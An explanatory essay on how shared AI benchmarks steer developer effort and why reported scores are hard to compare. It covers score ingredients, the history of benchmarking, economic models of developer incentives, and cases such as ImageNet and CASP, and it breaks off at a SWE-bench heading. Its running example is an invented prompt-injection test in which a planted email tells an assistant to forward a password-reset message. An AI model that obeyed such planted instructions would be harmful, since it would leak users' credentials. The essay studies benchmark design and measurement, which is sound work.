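# How shared benchmarks focus developer effort and affect the comparability of reported results

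## What a shared benchmark is and what a reported score contains

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It becomes a shared benchmark when many developers use it to report results. Product announcements, research papers and government assessments then cite its scores as evidence of what a system can do. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, include shared use in their definition, counting a dataset and a metric as a benchmark once a research community has adopted them as a common way to compare methods. Narrow benchmarks test one well-defined behaviour or skill, such as reading handwritten digits, while broad suites combine results for many skills into one number. Safety benchmarks are meant to measure harmful behaviour, resistance to misuse or attack, or honesty.

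In an invented example, two developers, North and South, each sell an AI assistant that reads email. A university group publishes a test of 500 tasks. Each task gives the assistant an ordinary job, such as summarising the week's messages, but one of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the latest password reset to an outside address. The group scores the test by attack success rate, the share of attacks that make a model do what it should refuse, for a stated number of attempts. North announces a rate of 4%, and South's is 9%. A reader wants to know which assistant resists such attacks better, and whether the test made either company improve.

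North appears to have done twice as well. This is unlikely to be luck, since with 500 tasks a gap of five points is about three times its standard error. It is harder to tell whether the test led North to improve. Even if North's rate had been 20% before the test came out, the fall to 4% wouldn't show that the test caused the improvement. A newer model has usually had more training of every kind, and North's engineers may have been working on planted instructions anyway after customers complained. To credit the test, one needs some idea of what would have happened without it.

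### Inside one score

Now suppose the reader finds the fine print.

| Ingredient | North, 4% | South, 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and version | 500 tasks, version 1.0 | 500 tasks, version 1.1, with 60 faulty tasks replaced |
| Prompt | The test's standard wording | South's wording, with a warning about instructions inside messages |
| Harness | The university group's public code | An outside laboratory's own code |
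| Scaffold | Mailbox tools and nothing else | South's full product, with a filter on incoming mail |
| Attempts | One per task | Ten per task, and one success counts |
| Compute | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
| Grader | A second language model | A program that checks outgoing mail |
| Who ran it | North | The outside laboratory |

The attempts alone can overturn the ranking. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls one attempt at a task a trial, and runs several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. North ran one, so its 4% is the chance that a single attack works. The laboratory that tested South ran ten and counted the task as lost if any of them succeeded. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

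$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.04$ and $k = 10$, North's rate becomes about 34%. South's 9% implies that a single attempt succeeds a little under 1% of the time. With the same number of attempts, South would look roughly four times better. But these conversions rely on the strong assumption that attempts are independent. If the same 20 tasks fail every time and the other 480 never do, North's rate stays at 4% however often the attacker tries. The reader therefore can't simply convert one figure into the other, and someone has to run both systems with the same number of attempts.

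The task set is the collection of test items, and it changes when its authors repair it. If the 60 faulty tasks in version 1.0 contained attacks that could never succeed, North's 20 failures came from 440 valid tasks, and its failure rate was 4.5% rather than 4%. The correction is small here but would be large if half the tasks were broken.

The prompt is the text that the model receives along with the task. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, collects its answers and scores them. A fault in the harness can distort the result. For example, if it cuts off a long mailbox before the planted message, it would record a successful defence against an attack that never reached the model. The scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps when it works as an agent, carrying out a job through a series of actions. South's scaffold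 includes a filter that may delete the attacker's message before the model reads anything. South's 9% is therefore a result for a product, while North's 4% is for something close to a bare model. Both are legitimate to measure, and a buyer probably cares about the product.

Compute allowed is how much processing the model may use on a task, which developers often control through a reasoning-effort setting or a cap on output length. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report this setting beside the result, because more effort generally raises both performance and cost. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, joins nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance covers automated tests of capability, not attack testing, but most of it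 also applies to the email case. The network also asks evaluators to report which company hosted the model and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Two hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one allows shorter inputs or stores the model's numbers at lower precision. Results still vary somewhat between runs even when the randomness in the model's choice of words is set to zero.

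The grader is whatever decides if an answer counts. A program that inspects outgoing mail won't count an email that the assistant drafted but never sent as a successful attack, while a language model acting as judge might. The International Network wants evaluators to check a representative sample of a language model's verdicts against human ones. Neither grader in the invented case penalises over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), so an assistant that declined to open any email would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

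North's figure is a first-party result, meaning a score that a developer measured and published for its own model. South's is a third-party result, because someone other than the developer measured it. A developer knows its model best and can often get better performance from it than an outsider can. It can also try many prompts and publish the best run. To prevent this, the network recommends tuning prompts and settings on one set of items and reporting results on another, and it calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

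Two scores are comparable when the difference between them reflects the systems and not the way they were tested. The International Network distinguishes grading, which should always be the same for every system, from the conditions under which models produce their answers, which may need to differ. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a poor score on an ill-suited prompt shows little about what the second model could do. Evaluators can hold the prompt fixed to see how systems behave under one set of conditions, or vary it to find each system's best performance, in which case they should document what changed. These approaches measure different things and can rank the same two systems differently.

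### Where the practice came from

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces the first machine-learning benchmark to Bell Labs in 1959. Bill Highleyman and a colleague there scanned the alphabet and the ten digits in the handwriting of 50 people and stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards. They tried Woody Bledsoe's recognition method and reported that they couldn't reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained his method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other 10, which may have been the first use of separate training and test data. He got about 60% of the characters wrong. C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, then got 41.7% wrong using the same cards and split, so the difference in error rates was evidence about their methods.

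Highleyman worked out the principles of such testing in his doctoral thesis. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) dates the thesis to 1959, while Hardt and Recht date it to 1961. Hardt and Recht think fewer than twenty copies of his data may ever have gone out. He had left the field by 1963, and few people remembered his data by the time benchmarks became common.

The later and more influential start came out of a quarrel over funding. John Pierce was a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team behind the first transistor. According to Centre Cournot's *Why HLT Works* (2015), he chaired a committee that reported on machine translation in 1966, and in 1969 he published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He complained that speech researchers built elaborate systems, spent a lot of money, and learned nothing definite. US government support for the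 field stopped for about a decade from the mid-1970s.

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, found a way to start it again in 1986. He brought in the agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to prepare shared speech datasets, and he judged the programme by performance on them. Raji and colleagues give much of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM as well. The arrangement became known as the common task framework, and it has three parts:

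- training data that anyone can use;
- competitors who have all signed up for the same task;
- a neutral scorer, who runs the entries on test data that the competitors never see.

A looser practice developed at about the same time. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began offering a collection of datasets for download, partly to compare his own algorithms with a rival family. Researchers quickly adopted the collection. However, no independent party scores results on a downloaded dataset, so the researcher who trains the model also tests it and records the score.

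Today's language-model benchmarks often resemble Aha's collection more than Wayne's programme. They keep the common task but mostly lack common training data, because each developer trains on its own largely undisclosed data. A score therefore mixes the effects of data, money and method. Many benchmarks have no neutral scorer, and many have public test items. In a January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only starting to emerge.

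In July 2026 NIST (2026) set out a programme to bring back third-party scoring. Developers volunteer their models, and the agency scores them on withheld data with common metrics. The initial tasks, which NIST's *FAQs* list as quantum dots, genomics data and video events, are very different from the uses of a general-purpose chatbot, and NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks.

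Benchmark tasks have also become broader. Raji and colleagues point out that the framework's founders built it for narrow practical jobs such as transcribing speech, where one can ask whether the test recordings resemble those the system will process in use. Later benchmarks claimed to measure "language understanding" or visual recognition in general, and there is no agreed practical job to compare their test items with. The objection is weaker against a narrow benchmark. The email test concerns a known attack, and a critic can name the kinds of planted instruction it leaves out.

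### Measuring and steering

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat benchmarks as measuring instruments and also describe them as the way the field coordinates research around shared problems. A benchmark works as a measure if its score is a good estimate of how well a system does a task, and it guides research if its existence changes what developers work on. Wayne's programme did both. The scores let DARPA see whether its money was producing progress, and, in an account that Hardt and Recht quote, researchers who had first objected to a test twice a year ended up testing themselves every hour.

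The trouble is that measurement depends on a condition that steering erodes. A test score is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll. For the estimate to hold on new cases, Freiesleben and Zezulka list sufficient conditions: the test items must be independent of the models, they must be independent draws from a single distribution (the one that the tester cares about), and there must be enough of them. When developers have fixed their models without any knowledge of the test, the mathematics is generous. As Hardt and Recht set out, the largest error across $k$ models on $n$ items then grows no faster than

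$$\sqrt{\log(k)/n},$$

so going from ten models to ten thousand only doubles the bound. But a developer who looks at the score, adjusts the model and tries again has made the next model depend on the test items, and this guarantee lapses. A 1973 textbook that Hardt and Recht quote already had a name for it: "training on the testing data". Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some dependence of this sort is tolerable, though the guaranteed error bounds may become much wider. The theory gives no figure for how far the scores on any particular, heavily reused test are off.

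In the email case, suppose South's engineers spend six months reducing their attack success rate. They might teach the model to treat text inside messages as information and never as orders, which would help against attacks nobody has written yet. Or they might teach it, without quite noticing, to recognise the phrasing the university group happened to use. The published score could fall by the same amount in either case.

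Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is a more direct way to lose independence. Suppose the university group posts its 500 tasks on a public website, with notes on which messages carry the attack, and North's software later collects that page along with millions of others as training text. North's next model may then do well on those 500 tasks but no better than before on a fresh set, even if nobody at North intended this. The International Network notes that training on a benchmark's format, even without its contents, can also raise a score, and recommends keeping questions or answers private as a protection. A model that searches the web for the answers during the test creates a similar problem, which the evaluator can prevent by cutting off internet access.

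A benchmark can also become less useful because systems have made genuine progress. Saturation occurs when top scores are so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates systems. The standard example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998 that usually has 10,000 test images. Hardt and Recht reproduce a leaderboard from February 1999 on which error rates ranged from 12% for a simple linear method to 0.7%, so the test clearly separated methods. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. They misclassify only about 13 images, some of which are hard for anyone to read, so a lead of two or three images means very little.

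Steering also causes displacement, which is the loss of effort on unmeasured qualities when developers move effort to a measured one. The score doesn't show this loss. The engineers who spent six months on planted instructions could have worked on something else, perhaps the accuracy of the assistant's summaries. How strongly a benchmark steers effort depends partly on its improvability, which is how much the score rises (or, for an attack success rate, falls) for a given amount of developer effort. If six months of work cuts South's attack success rate from 9% to 2%, its managers have a reason to fund the work and a number to announce. If the same six months cuts it only to 8.8%, they will probably move the engineers to something else, however serious the attack is.

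## Economic models of how developers respond to a shared score

South's managers must decide whether a better score is worth six months of work on planted instructions. Economists know this kind of problem from employment contracts, where an employer pays a worker by a measure of output that covers only some of the worker's duties. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) put a benchmark designer in the employer's place and an AI developer in the worker's. They point to the same distortion in schools that teach to the test, performance pay for doctors and police statistics.

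Models of this kind predict what a self-interested developer would do under assumed costs and rewards. They can show when a benchmark would draw effort and when it would cause displacement, but not the size of either effect for any real benchmark.

### One designer and one developer

The designer decides how much each test item counts and publishes the weighted total. The developer sees the weights and then divides its effort among activities such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on general text), fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward.

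| Symbol | Meaning | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Effort on each activity | Months spent on fine-tuning and on a mail filter |
| $y$ | Score on each item | Resistance to each kind of planted instruction |
| $A$ | How much a unit of each effort raises each score | One month on the filter adds two points |
| $\varepsilon$ | Noise in the scores | A training run that happens to turn out badly |
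| $\Sigma$ | How large the noise is, and how far it moves together across items | Bad runs that hurt every score at once |
| $C$ | How fast effort becomes more expensive, and how one activity changes the cost of another | Two projects that need the same engineers |
| $v$ | Weight of each item in the published score | The same weight for all 500 tasks |
| $r$ | The developer's dislike of risk | What South would give up to avoid a gamble on its score |
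| $w$ | Worth of each item to society | The harm that each kind of attack does |

Scores depend on effort and luck:

$$y = Aa + \varepsilon.$$

Effort costs $\frac{1}{2}a^\top C a$, so each further unit of an activity costs more than the last. (The mark $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, which makes the product a single number.) The published score is $v^\top y$, and the developer chooses its effort to maximise the expected score minus the cost of effort and a penalty for risk:

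$$v^\top A a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^\top C a - \tfrac{r}{2}v^\top \Sigma v.$$

At the best choice, a little more of any activity adds as much to the score as it adds to the cost. This gives

$$a^* = C^{-1}A^\top v,$$

where $C^{-1}$, the inverse of $C$, does the job of dividing by cost. The developer does more of an activity if it raises heavily weighted items and less of it if it is expensive. The expected scores then come to $Mv$, where

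$$M = AC^{-1}A^\top$$

is the matrix version of improvability. A number on its diagonal is how far an item's score rises when the designer gives that item one more unit of weight. A number off the diagonal is how far the score rises when the extra weight goes to a different item.

The designer wants the weights that make the value of the improvements as large as possible, after subtracting the cost of the effort and the risk that the developer bears. Those weights are

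$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw.$$

If there is no noise, or the developer doesn't mind risk, $v^*$ equals $w$ and each item should count for what it is worth. Otherwise, noise lowers the optimal weights because it exposes the developer to more risk, which the designer counts as a loss. For any given weights, the developer works just as hard on a noisy test as on a precise one, because the risk penalty above doesn't contain $a$.

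With one item and one activity the formula shrinks to

$$v^* = \frac{xw}{x + rs},$$

where $x$ is the improvability and $s$ the variance of the noise. The figures in this example and the ones after it are illustrative and don't come from Haupt and colleagues. Take $x = 4$, $w = 1$ and $r = 1$. With noise of 1, 4 and 16, the best weight is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so a noisy test should carry less weight. The expected improvement, $xv^*$, falls from 3.2 to 2 to 0.8. Improvability matters even more, because it enters twice, once through the weight and once through the response to it. At a noise level of 4, raising $x$ from 1 to 4 lifts the expected improvement from 0.2 to 2, which is tenfold.

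### What happens to the unmeasured task

Two tasks are enough for displacement to appear. Suppose the email assistant has two qualities, resistance to planted instructions and accuracy of summaries. Each unit of work on one quality raises it by one point and leaves the other unchanged, so $A$ is the identity matrix. Effort is measured relative to its usual level, so a negative number is a cut. Let $C$ have ones on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. More work on one quality then makes work on the other harder, perhaps because both need the same engineers.

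If the benchmark rewards resistance alone, the developer's best response is to put 1.33 more units of effort into resistance and 0.67 fewer into accuracy. If it rewards both equally, the best response is 0.67 more units for each. Changing the 0.5 to −0.5 makes the two kinds of work support each other, so rewarding resistance alone also raises effort on accuracy. Training a model to keep track of who wrote which part of a text might have this effect, since it could help the model both write summaries and resist attacks.

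| How the two kinds of work interact | Efforts (resistance, accuracy) if only resistance counts | Efforts if both count equally |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (0.5 off the diagonal) | 1.33, −0.67 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| They are independent (0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| They support each other (−0.5) | 1.33, 0.67 | 2, 2 |

A narrow benchmark therefore harms or helps the unmeasured task depending on whether the two kinds of work compete or support each other. It is impossible to tell which is happening from the measured score, because resistance rises by 1.33 in both the first row and the last. Finding out requires measuring the summaries separately.

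Suppose the two qualities matter equally and there is no noise. When work on one quality undermines the other, the narrow benchmark produces a net improvement worth 0.67 (1.33 minus 0.67) for effort that costs 0.67, so society gains nothing. When work on one also helps the other, the same benchmark produces an improvement worth 2 at the same cost. But adding accuracy to the test halves the improvement in resistance in the first row. If planted instructions are the urgent problem and slightly worse summaries are tolerable, the narrow test is still the better choice. The model can't establish whether real safety qualities compete or support each other, which is an empirical question.

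Haupt and colleagues tried to measure the model's inputs on OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. To measure improvability, they used a family of small research models whose makers had varied the amount of each kind of training. Fine-tuning on examples was the most efficient way to improve about half the items, reinforcement learning was most efficient for 35%, and pretraining for 14%. The items best suited to pretraining took a median of 29 times as many resources to improve as those best suited to fine-tuning. If every item counts equally, as in most benchmarks, a developer in the model will work on the items that fine-tuning can improve. To measure noise, they compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. After adjustment for difficulty, items from HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a passage) were about three times as noisy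 as items from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

These estimates come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones, and Haupt and colleagues don't know whether the difference in scale biases the estimates upward or downward. Their measure of an item's worth is also narrow, since it is based on what American workers would like AI to do in their jobs. In larger systems, some items are probably still easier to improve than others, but I don't expect the dollar figures to carry over.

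### When developers compete

The model so far has one developer, paid in proportion to its score. In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues let two identical developers compete for a prize that goes to the higher score. The best weights keep the same form, but a number that depends on the contest replaces $r$. This number is negative when the prize is large compared with the value of the improvements. Competition then leads to too much effort, and the formula shifts weight towards the noisier items, which weakens the competition. Whether noisy tests should get less weight therefore depends on how strong the competition is.

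Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model a larger contest and ask whether a common leaderboard makes developers alike. Each developer $i$ spreads its investment over several categories, such as coding and creative writing, and ends up with a capability $\theta_{ik}$ in each category $k$. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus the cost of what it invested:

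$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k q_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c_i.$$

$N$ is the number of developers, $q_k$ is the weight of category $k$ on the leaderboard, $c_i$ is the cost, and $\sigma$ turns a lead in capability into a probability of winning. A developer with a small lead wins slightly more than half the time.

Developers also differ in their production functions, meaning how well they turn investment into capability. If two developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices where no developer gains by changing only its own) in which they build identical capabilities. Similar production functions lead to similar capabilities, as long as small differences don't upset the equilibrium.

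Comparative advantage can keep developers investing in different categories. In one of the paper's examples, each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its own strong category as in the other. Each invests only in its strong category, even though the leaderboard weights the two equally. At that point, a little money moved into the weaker category would earn back half its cost.

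Developers that use different methods can still end up with similar products. In another example, the two developers have nearly opposite production functions, so the kind of investment that mainly improves the first category for one developer mainly improves the second category for the other. They end up with almost exactly the same balance of capabilities because the leaderboard puts 65% of its weight on one category, and each developer uses a different kind of investment to improve it.

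Raman and colleagues tested which pattern holds in practice using ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved most where they were weakest. When a developer replaced its best model, each 10 points by which it had trailed in a category was associated with an additional 4.8-point improvement there. Some of that could be a statistical artefact, since a model whose rating is low by chance tends to look better next time, but in a separate check they estimated the artefact at roughly 1 point in 10.

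Performance has converged, but the evidence on whether the products have become alike is weaker. Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average, and found that what remained was about as similar between developers as chance would produce. But subtracting the category average also removes any strength that all developers share, so this comparison would miss a shift towards coding by every company at once. Two other findings are more informative. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above or below expectation in every quarter, so some differences last. The overall size of the differences also grew and later shrank, which suggests that the products have recently become somewhat more alike.

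Users, meanwhile, have spread across more developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use (a count that gives more weight to those with more traffic) rose by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that leaderboards caused the convergence. Every developer in the data faced the same leaderboard, and companies would fix their models' weak spots for paying customers even without a leaderboard.

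### Rewards for rank

In that contest, a slightly better model wins slightly more often. The rewards from publicity are often less gradual, and first place may be worth far more than a close second. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study developers who care about rank and can raise their scores with training aimed at the benchmark. In their model, this training doesn't change a system's underlying quality.

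Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second and overtaking the leader costs 3. The second developer will overtake, the first then has reason to respond, and no set of choices is stable. If overtaking costs 12, the second developer won't try, and the ranking follows underlying quality. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when any developer can pass the one directly above it for less than the higher rank is worth, the game has no equilibrium in which developers make definite choices. If such an equilibrium does exist, no developer does any benchmark-specific training in it. The risk of instability is greatest where scores are close together, as on saturated tests and on very hard ones that every model fails. The shrinking gaps on LM Arena suggest that close scores have become more common.

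Their remedy is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. This uses up the easy gains. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with different sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking on a test of pronoun puzzles. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, changing the ranking would take an estimated 384,668 extra steps, a figure extrapolated from fitted curves. The method also requires the evaluator to have permission and the means to train every model. On a safety benchmark, training North's and South's assistants to resist planted instructions before testing them would show how well each can learn to resist, but a buyer needs to know how the product on sale behaves.

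Donahue and Raghavan (2026) raise a different objection to rewarding wins in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*. They suppose that users pick a model for each task, usually but not always the better one, and that a new entrant has a fixed total of quality to divide among tasks. In their example, an existing model has quality 5 on each of two tasks. An entrant with a total of 8 wins 27% of the time if it splits its quality evenly and 48% if it puts everything into one task. With a total of 12, it wins 73% of the time by splitting evenly and 50% by specialising. A strong entrant that wants to win often will therefore divide its quality between the tasks.

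Users would be better off if the entrant specialised. Under the example's assumptions, they can expect a quality of about 11.5 over both tasks with the even split. With the specialist they can expect 17, because they still have the old model for the other task. Donahue and Raghavan propose weighting each win by the quality of the answer, and prove that this leaves users better off whenever a strong entrant would otherwise even out its chances of winning.

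The size of that advantage depends on developers being able to trade quality on one task for quality on another at a constant rate, but the last points on any task are usually the hardest to get. It also depends on users being able to choose a different model for each task, such as one for code and another for translation. Users can't split the work this way when the same assistant must summarise an email accurately and resist an attack hidden in it, so for safety qualities they may need an even spread.

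### Narrow tests, broad tests and control of the design

A developer can rig a narrow benchmark by training on one task. Broad suites should be harder to rig, and in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how much harder. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a task's test data resembles bribing a voter. For each model, they find the smallest number of tasks on which its developer would have to cheat for it to rank first.

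| Suite | Median number of tasks if the suite averages scores | Median number if it averages win rates |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 22 |

A win rate here is the share of other models that a model beats on a task. Win rates probably give more protection than plain averages because the leaders already beat nearly every other model, so a developer who cheats can pull only slightly ahead on any one task. With plain averages, a perfect score on some tasks can make up for mediocre results elsewhere. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under win rates, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on is computationally hard in the worst case. This gives little protection in practice, since good approximate methods exist.

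A narrow benchmark is useful because it concentrates developers' effort, and adding tasks weakens that incentive. If resistance to planted instructions is one of 24 equally weighted tasks, and work on each task is independent, the principal-agent model predicts that it will draw a twenty-fourth of the effort that a dedicated test with the same total reward would. Breadth also protects against cheating, which the designer of a narrow test has to guard against on a single target. Gordienko and colleagues also cite earlier work by Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, who used a theorem from voting theory to illustrate a related trade-off between the diversity of a suite's tasks and the sensitivity of its ranking.

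Developers also have a reason to influence what the test contains. In the principal-agent model, a developer who responds optimally is left with a payoff of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top M v - \tfrac{r}{2}v^\top\Sigma v.$$

Society's values, $w$, don't appear in it. The developer benefits when the score puts weight on whatever it can improve reliably and with little effort, however little that matters to anyone else. In a contest, the developer also wants weight on whatever it already does better than its rivals. Suppose North beats South 90% of the time on attacks hidden in plain text and 30% of the time on attacks hidden in attachments. With equal weights, North wins 60% overall. If North persuades the designers to put 80% of the weight on plain text, it wins 78% without improving anything.

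Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why designers may be open to such influence. An item separates the best systems only if its difficulty is close to what they can do, so the useful items get harder as models improve, and few experts can write them. In their model, if a benchmark's validity halves, the variance of its random error quadruples. In the one-task example above, this would raise the noise level from 4 to 16 and cut the best weight from 0.5 to 0.2. Maintaining validity means continually paying for new items, but a private producer spends too little because it receives only part of a valid test's total benefit.

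Developers are natural funders of benchmarks because they have money and a direct interest in the results. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls a benchmark has power over the public account of AI progress. They recommend keeping live test items secret, publishing the procedures, and putting independent bodies with lasting public funding in charge. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the items, but also harder for outsiders to spot a slanted selection, so it matters a good deal that whoever chooses them is independent.

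### When the gains would be large and useful

In these models, a narrow benchmark produces large gains when moderate effort raises the score substantially, the score is precise, and a better score rewards the developer. The gains are useful only if the tested behaviour matters outside the test and improving it supports other valuable work, or at least displaces little of it. A benchmark for a known attack with a known class of defences could meet all of these conditions. A benchmark for a vague quality such as general trustworthiness would probably be too imprecise to meet them.

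The most doubtful assumption is that a higher score means a better system. Haupt and colleagues value the scores themselves, so in their model any increase on a worthwhile item counts as progress. Chen and colleagues assume instead that the effort developers spend on a benchmark adds nothing to quality. Both models therefore assume an answer to whether benchmark-driven gains are real.

A small extension of the principal-agent model gives the developer two activities that cost the same. One makes the assistant more resistant to attack and raises the score by 1 per unit of effort, while the other teaches it the test's phrasing and raises the score by 2. With a weight of 1, the developer puts 1 unit into the real improvement and 2 into the phrasing. The score rises by 5, of which 1 comes from the real improvement. A designer who sees only scores would conclude that the item is five times as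 improvable as it is. With noise of 4 and the other values as before, the formula would lead that designer to a weight of 0.56, but the right weight is 0.11 if only the real improvement counts as valuable. High improvability can therefore be a reason to use a benchmark or a warning that it is easy to game. Haupt and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning is the cheapest way to improve half the items could mean either, because fine-tuning is also a convenient way to teach a model the format of a test.

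Another weakness is that the formulas treat the published score as the developer's income. Benchmark designers rarely pay developers, whose rewards come from customers, investors and regulators, so Chen and colleagues treat the value of a rank as something the designer can't control. If South's customers never ask about planted instructions, a heavy weight on them in a published score will change little. The models also leave out some of developers' choices, such as which systems to enter and which results to disclose. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for leaderboards based on votes.

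## What happened to scores and research effort after well-known benchmarks appeared

Unlike the economic models, the histories of real benchmarks show how fast scores rose and who did the work. They are much weaker evidence about why scores rose, because scores have risen on nearly every test as AI systems have become more capable. A history is therefore most informative when something other than general progress changed at a known date, or when models improved in general but the score stayed the same.

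| Benchmark | Narrow task | Best scores | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | Name the main object in a photograph, from 1,000 categories | Error with five guesses: 28% (2010), 26% (2011), 16% (2012), 12% (2013), 6.7% (2014), 3.6% (2015), 3.0% (2016), 2.3% (2017) | University and company research groups, including Toronto (2012), Google (2014) and Microsoft (2015) |
| CASP | Predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence | Hardest targets, out of 100: about 40 (2016), just under 60 (2018), 87 (2020) | Academic groups for two decades, then DeepMind |
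| SWE-bench | Fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project | 1.96% (October 2023); on the later Verified set, about 60% to nearly 100% within a year | Academics, start-ups and the large AI companies |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Work out the rule of a grid puzzle from a few examples | 20% (2020), 33% (2023), 55.5% (November 2024) | Contest teams, later joined by start-ups and AI companies |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder puzzles | 3.0% (May 2025), 54% (late 2025), 92.5% (July 2026) | Mostly the large AI companies |

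### Contests in vision and biology

The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017, and Hardt and Recht call it a showcase for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The largest fall in error came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat every other kind of entry by more than ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. AlexNet differed in size, with 60 million adjustable numbers to LeNet's 10,000, and its makers used graphics cards to make training it possible.

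The basic method had been around for over twenty years. ImageNet helped it succeed by supplying 1.3 million labelled photographs, far more than academic researchers had ever had, and by providing a result that sceptics found hard to dismiss. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept it. The change came quickly, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the shift to deep learning, counts 2013 as the first year of that shift.

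DARPA's speech programme had settled a similar argument in 1987. Koch and Peterson describe how a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University, then won decisively the next year against a larger field. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". In both cases, researchers changed methods because of a common score, which is a larger effect than each team refining its existing method.

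It is less clear that deep learning needed ImageNet. Researchers had shown in 2007 that graphics cards could greatly speed up neural network training, and Koch and Peterson mention parallel advances on other image collections and in language. The shift to deep learning would probably have come anyway, though perhaps later. ImageNet also provided training data, so its history doesn't show how much of its effect came from the scored contest and how much from the large free dataset. A benchmark with only a test shouldn't be expected to have the same effect.

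CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, teams submit predictions, and independent assessors score them. Because the answers are new each time, nobody can do well by memorising old ones. Progress on the hardest targets was slow for years, and in 2016 the best team still typically scored around 40 out of 100.

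DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then entered the contest. DeepMind reports that its first system, AlphaFold, scored just under 60 on those targets in 2018, and that AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. The contest had changed little, but DeepMind brought a large budget and expertise in deep learning. Public databases of protein sequences and structures had also grown, which helped all entrants. CASP gave DeepMind a well-defined goal and a credible way to prove success, but for more than twenty years the same goal had not been enough to produce such a jump.

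### A sponsor that paid for attention

Face recognition is an early example of a sponsor using a benchmark to build up a field. From 1993 to 1997 the US Defense Department's counterdrug technology office funded FERET, a programme that paid research groups to develop face-recognition methods, collected photographs of more than a thousand people, and tested the methods on images that the developers hadn't seen. Until then, researchers had mostly reported results on their own small image collections, which made the figures hard to compare.

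NIST later charted how often the best face recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person, with false matches limited to one in a thousand. The failure rate was 79% in 1993, 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. The later figures come from successors to the FERET test, and the 2006 test used much sharper photographs, so better cameras account for some of the gain. FERET attracted researchers to the problem, but its sponsor funded research, data and testing together, and the record doesn't show what effect the test would have had without the research grants.

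Sponsors kept their influence over this field. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets in face-recognition papers. These four accounted for about a third of dataset use. A sponsor that pays for a popular benchmark gets to decide which version of the problem researchers work on.

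### SWE-bench and the pull of the market

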